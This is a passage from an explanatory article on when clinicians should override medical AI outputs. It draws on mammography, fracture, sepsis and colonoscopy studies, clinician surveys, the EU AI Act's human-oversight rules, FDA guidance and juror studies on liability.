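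The viewer showed 2,233 alerts. Radiologists kept their own answer in 1,156 cases (52%) and changed it in 1,077. When a reader finds something suspicious, the readers and a senior radiologist discuss the case and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. They recalled 541 of the women whose alerts a radiologist had accepted, and 204 of them (38%) had cancer, compared with about 15% of all women recalled in the study.

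Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were correct. If 5% of the women who had these alerts had cancer, radiologists would have rejected correct alerts for roughly 58 women, though the other reader might still have caught some of the cancers. If none had cancer, the rejections spared many women a needless recall. Eisemann and colleagues plan to follow the women for two to three years to find out.

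More is known about the opposite disagreement, in which radiologists doubted the AI's "normal" tag. The AI tagged 154,891 examinations in the AI-supported group as normal, and radiologists sent 8,032 of them for discussion anyway. These discussions led to 1,905 recalls and 20 cancer diagnoses, or one diagnosis for every 95 recalls. The accepted alerts led to one for every 2.7 recalls. Overriding the "normal" tag was still worthwhile if missing one of those cancers would have been more than 94 times as bad as a needless recall.

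Eisemann and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations tagged as normal. Compared with standard screening, the recall rate would have been 15% lower, rather than the observed 2.5%, and cancer detection would have been 16.7% higher, rather than the observed 17.6%. So the human check on "normal" tags found few extra cancers and led to about a fifth of the needless recalls in the AI-supported group. The estimate leaves out cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed.

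That check may also have been cursory. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged as normal and 30 seconds on those without a tag. Normal mammograms are probably quicker to read, but the tag could also have influenced radiologists, because they could see it in the worklist before opening the images. The alert appeared only after they had given an answer. Eisemann and colleagues acknowledge that the tag may exploit automation bias, and suggest that this could help by discouraging false recalls.

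PRAIM did not assign examinations to the AI at random. Some radiologists used the AI viewer mostly for examinations tagged as normal and switched to other software for the rest. Eisemann and colleagues, some of whom work for the AI's maker, Vara, corrected for this statistically when they compared AI-supported with standard screening. The counts of alerts and overrides above are not corrected for it.

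In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial with 54,991 women, an AI and two radiologists each read every mammogram. If any of the three flagged it, radiologists discussed whether to recall the woman. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* gives the share of flagged women recalled and the share of those recalls that found cancer. The table combines these shares to show how many cancers were found after discussion per 1,000 flagged mammograms.

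| Flagged by | Recalled per 1,000 flagged | Recalls that found cancer | Cancers found per 1,000 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 142 | 3.4% | 5 |
| Both radiologists | 572 | 2.5% | 14 |
| AI only | 46 | 22% | 10 |
| AI and one radiologist | 386 | 25% | 97 |
| AI and both radiologists | 826 | 34.2% | 282 |

Radiologists dismissed 95% of the mammograms that only the AI had flagged, compared with 86% of those that only one radiologist had flagged. Yet among the patients they recalled, cancer was more than six times as likely to be found when only the AI had flagged the mammogram as when only one radiologist had.

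The 22% applies to the 46 women in every 1,000 whom radiologists found most worrying. It is a poor guide to the cancer rate among the 954 they cleared, so it is weak evidence that radiologists should have recalled many more of the women flagged by the AI. If 1% of the cleared women had cancer, radiologists missed about as many cancers in the discussions as they found, but if 0.1% did, they missed about one. The researchers suspect that radiologists trust a colleague more than the AI, but note that the AI may also flag signs that are harder for a radiologist to see. They planned to settle this by counting interval cancers, as the MASAI trial did.

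The results for "both radiologists" are more reliable because the recalled women had further tests. When two radiologists flagged a mammogram and the AI did not, more than half of the women were recalled, and tests found no cancer in 97.5% of those recalls. On this evidence, reviewing the radiologists' flags again might spare more women a needless recall than being stricter about the AI's flags.

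Some of the cancers that only the AI flagged may never have caused harm. Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* reports that 13% of AI-only recalls found an invasive cancer, compared with 3.07% of recalls started by one radiologist. This implies that about four in ten of the AI-only cancers were in situ, compared with one in ten of those from the radiologist-started recalls. In PRAIM, 30% of the cancers found through accepted alerts were in situ, compared with 19% of all the cancers. A radiologist who dismisses a harmless in-situ cancer has overridden a correct output, but the patient may be better off.

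### Fractures that a specialist checked

Another expert can settle disagreements without years of follow-up. Gurabi, Hosseini-Begtary and colleagues (2026), in *The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography*, compared fracture-detection software with radiologists' reports at one centre. Radiologists worked without the software for about two weeks in November 2023 and could choose to look at its output for about two weeks in February 2024. A radiologist specialising in bones and joints then read all the X-rays to decide which fractures were real.

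In February, the software and the reports disagreed in 144 of 1,143 cases. The published totals imply that the software was right in 76 of these and the radiologists in 68. Splitting the disagreements by who reported the fracture is more useful:

| Period | Only the software reported a fracture | Only the radiologist reported a fracture |
|---|---|---|
| November, no access to AI | 93 cases; fracture real in 63 (68%) | 89 cases; fracture real in 71 (80%) |
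| February, optional AI | 88 cases; fracture real in 57 (65%) | 56 cases; fracture real in 37 (66%) |

When only the radiologist or only the software reported a fracture, the report was right about two-thirds of the time or more. If the hospital would put on a splint or order another scan at a 20% chance of a fracture, it should act on a report from either. At that threshold, radiologists should overrule the software's fracture reports only if they are right to do so more than 80% of the time. In February they were right in 31 of 88 cases (35%).

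Not all of those 88 cases were overrides, since a radiologist may never have opened the software's output. The number of real fractures that only the software reported fell only from 63 to 57 once radiologists had access to it, so many radiologists probably either did not look at the output or did not act on it. The share of fractures they caught also barely changed, from 89.1% in November to 89.9% in February.

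The comparison between the two months is shaky, though. The software's own share rose from 87.8% to 93.5%, and Gurabi and colleagues name only one version of it, so the fractures in February may have been easier to see. The specialist also had no clinical information about the patients. The software, the radiologist and the specialist could all have missed a fracture too faint to show on the X-ray.

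### Sepsis alerts that clinicians did not confirm

Sepsis patients recover or get worse within days, so researchers can follow up rejected alerts quickly. The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), used at five US hospitals, prompts clinicians to confirm or dismiss each sepsis alert. Henry and colleagues reported in 2022 that clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts and confirmed 38% of those they evaluated.

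Leaving 62% of alerts unconfirmed could be about right, because most of a sepsis model's alerts can be false, as they were with Epic's newer model.

In a companion study, Adams and colleagues looked at 6,877 patients with sepsis whose alert came before any antibiotics. After adjusting for how ill the patients were, they found that the in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. Henry and colleagues found that the first antibiotic order also came almost two hours sooner when clinicians confirmed the alert within three hours.

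These results suggest that ignoring a correct sepsis alert is dangerous, but neither study assigned clinicians' responses at random. A doctor already at the bedside will confirm an alert sooner, and might have treated the patient sooner even without the alert. The comparison group also mixed alerts that clinicians dismissed with alerts they confirmed late or never opened, so the comparison does not show the effect of overrides alone.

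The mortality study included only patients with sepsis, so every dismissal in it was a mistake. It left out patients without sepsis who avoided unnecessary antibiotics because of a dismissal. Researchers would have to count both groups to find out whether clinicians' dismissals did more good than harm.

### Does the skill to override last?

A doctor who relies on AI every day may lose some of the skill she needs to catch its mistakes. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked for this loss at four Polish centres that had introduced polyp-detection software. They compared colonoscopies that doctors did without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

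ThePrint reports that each of the doctors had performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies, and concludes that growing reliance on AI is eroding clinicians' abilities.

The study does not fully support that conclusion. Outside experts pointed out that the centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, up from 795 in the first, so tired or hurried doctors could explain part of the drop. The study was not randomised, so the patients examined without the software may have differed from earlier patients. Even with the software on, doctors found adenomas in about 25% of patients, below the earlier 28.4%. Since trials show that such software usually raises detection, something besides lost skill had probably changed.

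The study also measured only one of the skills that overriding requires, which is finding polyps without the software. A doctor who finds fewer polyps by herself will catch fewer of those the software misses, but she may still recognize when the software has drawn a box around a bubble. A trial could test both skills by switching the software off for randomly chosen patients and recording which boxes doctors reject when it is on.

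Wolters Kluwer's *Clinicians and patients are calling for greater oversight in healthcare AI use*, a 2026 US survey, found that 77% of doctors and 70% of nurses were concerned about losing skills through overreliance on AI. O'Reilly (2026), in *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally*, reports a larger survey by the American Medical Association, in which 88% of nearly 1,700 doctors had at least some concern about skill loss. When asked about today's students and trainees, 70% were very or somewhat concerned. Both surveys measured how common the worry is, not whether clinicians' skills have declined.

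### What clinicians ask for

Clinicians mostly want to keep the final decision. In *AI in medical diagnosis*, Göndöcs and Dörfler (2024) interviewed 17 dermatologists about using AI to diagnose melanoma, and all said the physician must decide. None had used AI with patients, so their answers are expectations, and 11 worked at a clinic where one of the researchers was a director.

One clinician described a more careful policy than "the physician decides". If the AI called a mole a melanoma and she thought it harmless, she would still remove it. She would add treatment on the AI's advice but not withhold it. That makes sense because a missed melanoma can kill, while an unnecessary excision leaves a small scar. The fracture audit supports a similar rule.

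The dermatologists wanted scientific proof that the system worked, and to know who had designed it and how it learned. Many accepted that nobody might be able to explain a particular prediction. These views are closer to London's call for careful testing than to a demand for a heat map with every result.

*Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (Alattal, Khoshravan Azar and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops that the UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA, held with clinicians, regulators and data scientists. As an example, the group discussed models that predict heart attacks from artificial patient records. In a pilot study, explanations of individual predictions raised clinicians' trust and accuracy overall, but clinicians also relied too much on the AI's suggestions. The group recommended training for everyone involved and thought other kinds of explanation were needed, such as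 what would have to change in a patient's record to change the prediction.

In the Wolters Kluwer survey, 73% of clinicians were somewhat or very confident that they could judge whether an AI's answer was clinically valid without looking it up. The company's chief medical officer, Peter Bonis, told Healthcare Dive that more than the remaining quarter may be unable to spot false information. For example, an AI can cite one accurate study and leave out others with contrary findings, and a doctor who reads only the answer would have no reason to object. Most clinicians (77%) said they check AI answers, often in databases such as UpToDate. Wolters Kluwer sells UpToDate and its own AI decision support, so it has a commercial interest in that finding.

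Few clinicians know what their employer expects of them when they disagree with an AI. Only 27% of the clinicians surveyed knew how their workplace was handling AI governance. Of those, 22% (about 6% of all the clinicians surveyed) said their workplace had a policy on which responsibilities belong to clinicians and which to AI tools.

### The legal power to override

The European Union's AI Act will require that clinicians be able to override many medical AI systems. Article 14 requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse an output. Another article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

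These duties are not yet in force. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, including medical devices (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). In December 2025 the European Commission also proposed changing the medical-device rules so that these duties would no longer apply directly to such devices.

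Article 14 gives clinicians the power to override but sets no test of whether their overrides are right. In the Barrett's esophagus experiment, most of the endoscopists' overrides were wrong. A hospital could give its doctors the power to override, train them and document everything, and still get worse diagnoses than the AI alone would have given. But the article says that oversight should aim to reduce risks to health, so a regulator could reasonably ask for evidence that it reduces them.

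Yu and colleagues suggest that hospitals log the model's confidence, its explanation, the cut-off that applied and the final decision. This would help show who decided what, but hospitals would also need to record the eventual diagnosis to tell whether the decision was right.

A 2016 US act exempts some decision-support software from medical-device regulation if, among other conditions, a clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendations and so does not have to rely mainly on them. Software that analyses medical images still counts as a device. In January 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance to say that it does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

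The exemption assumes that doctors who can see the reasons will notice when they are bad. But in the study by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning nearly always accepted a correct diagnosis even when the reasoning was faulty. The reasons a language model writes may also not be the ones that produced its recommendation.

Doctors also have to consider how a court would judge an override. In the American Medical Association's survey, clear liability rules came first among the regulatory steps that doctors said would build their trust in AI. Researchers have studied how jurors might judge overrides by asking members of the public to act as jurors in invented cases.

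In a 2021 study by Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, about 2,000 US adults read about a doctor whose choice of drug dose harmed a patient. When the AI had recommended the standard dose, participants judged the doctor more favourably for following the advice than for rejecting it. When the AI had recommended an unusual dose, rejecting the advice and giving the standard dose did not help the doctor in the same way.

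In 2025, Bernstein and colleagues asked 1,334 US adults about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. For the bleed, about 73% sided with the patient if an AI had found it and the radiologist had disagreed, compared with 50% if the AI had missed it too and 56% if there was no AI. For the cancer, the figures were about 79%, 64% and 65%. Telling participants how often the AI's flags were false reduced the share who sided with the patient, to about half for the bleed.

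Real juries hear experts and argue with one another, so verdicts may differ. But if doctors expect jurors to react like this, fear of a lawsuit could change whom they treat. In the earlier pneumonia example, a missed case was four times as bad as a needless course of antibiotics, which gave a decision threshold of 20%. Suppose the risk of being sued makes a missed pneumonia feel twice as bad to the doctor when an AI has flagged it. Her threshold then drops to 1/9, about 11%. If a blood result the AI didn't have lowers a patient's probability of pneumonia to 15%, overriding the AI is better for the patient, but the risk of being sued gives the doctor a reason to prescribe antibiotics anyway.
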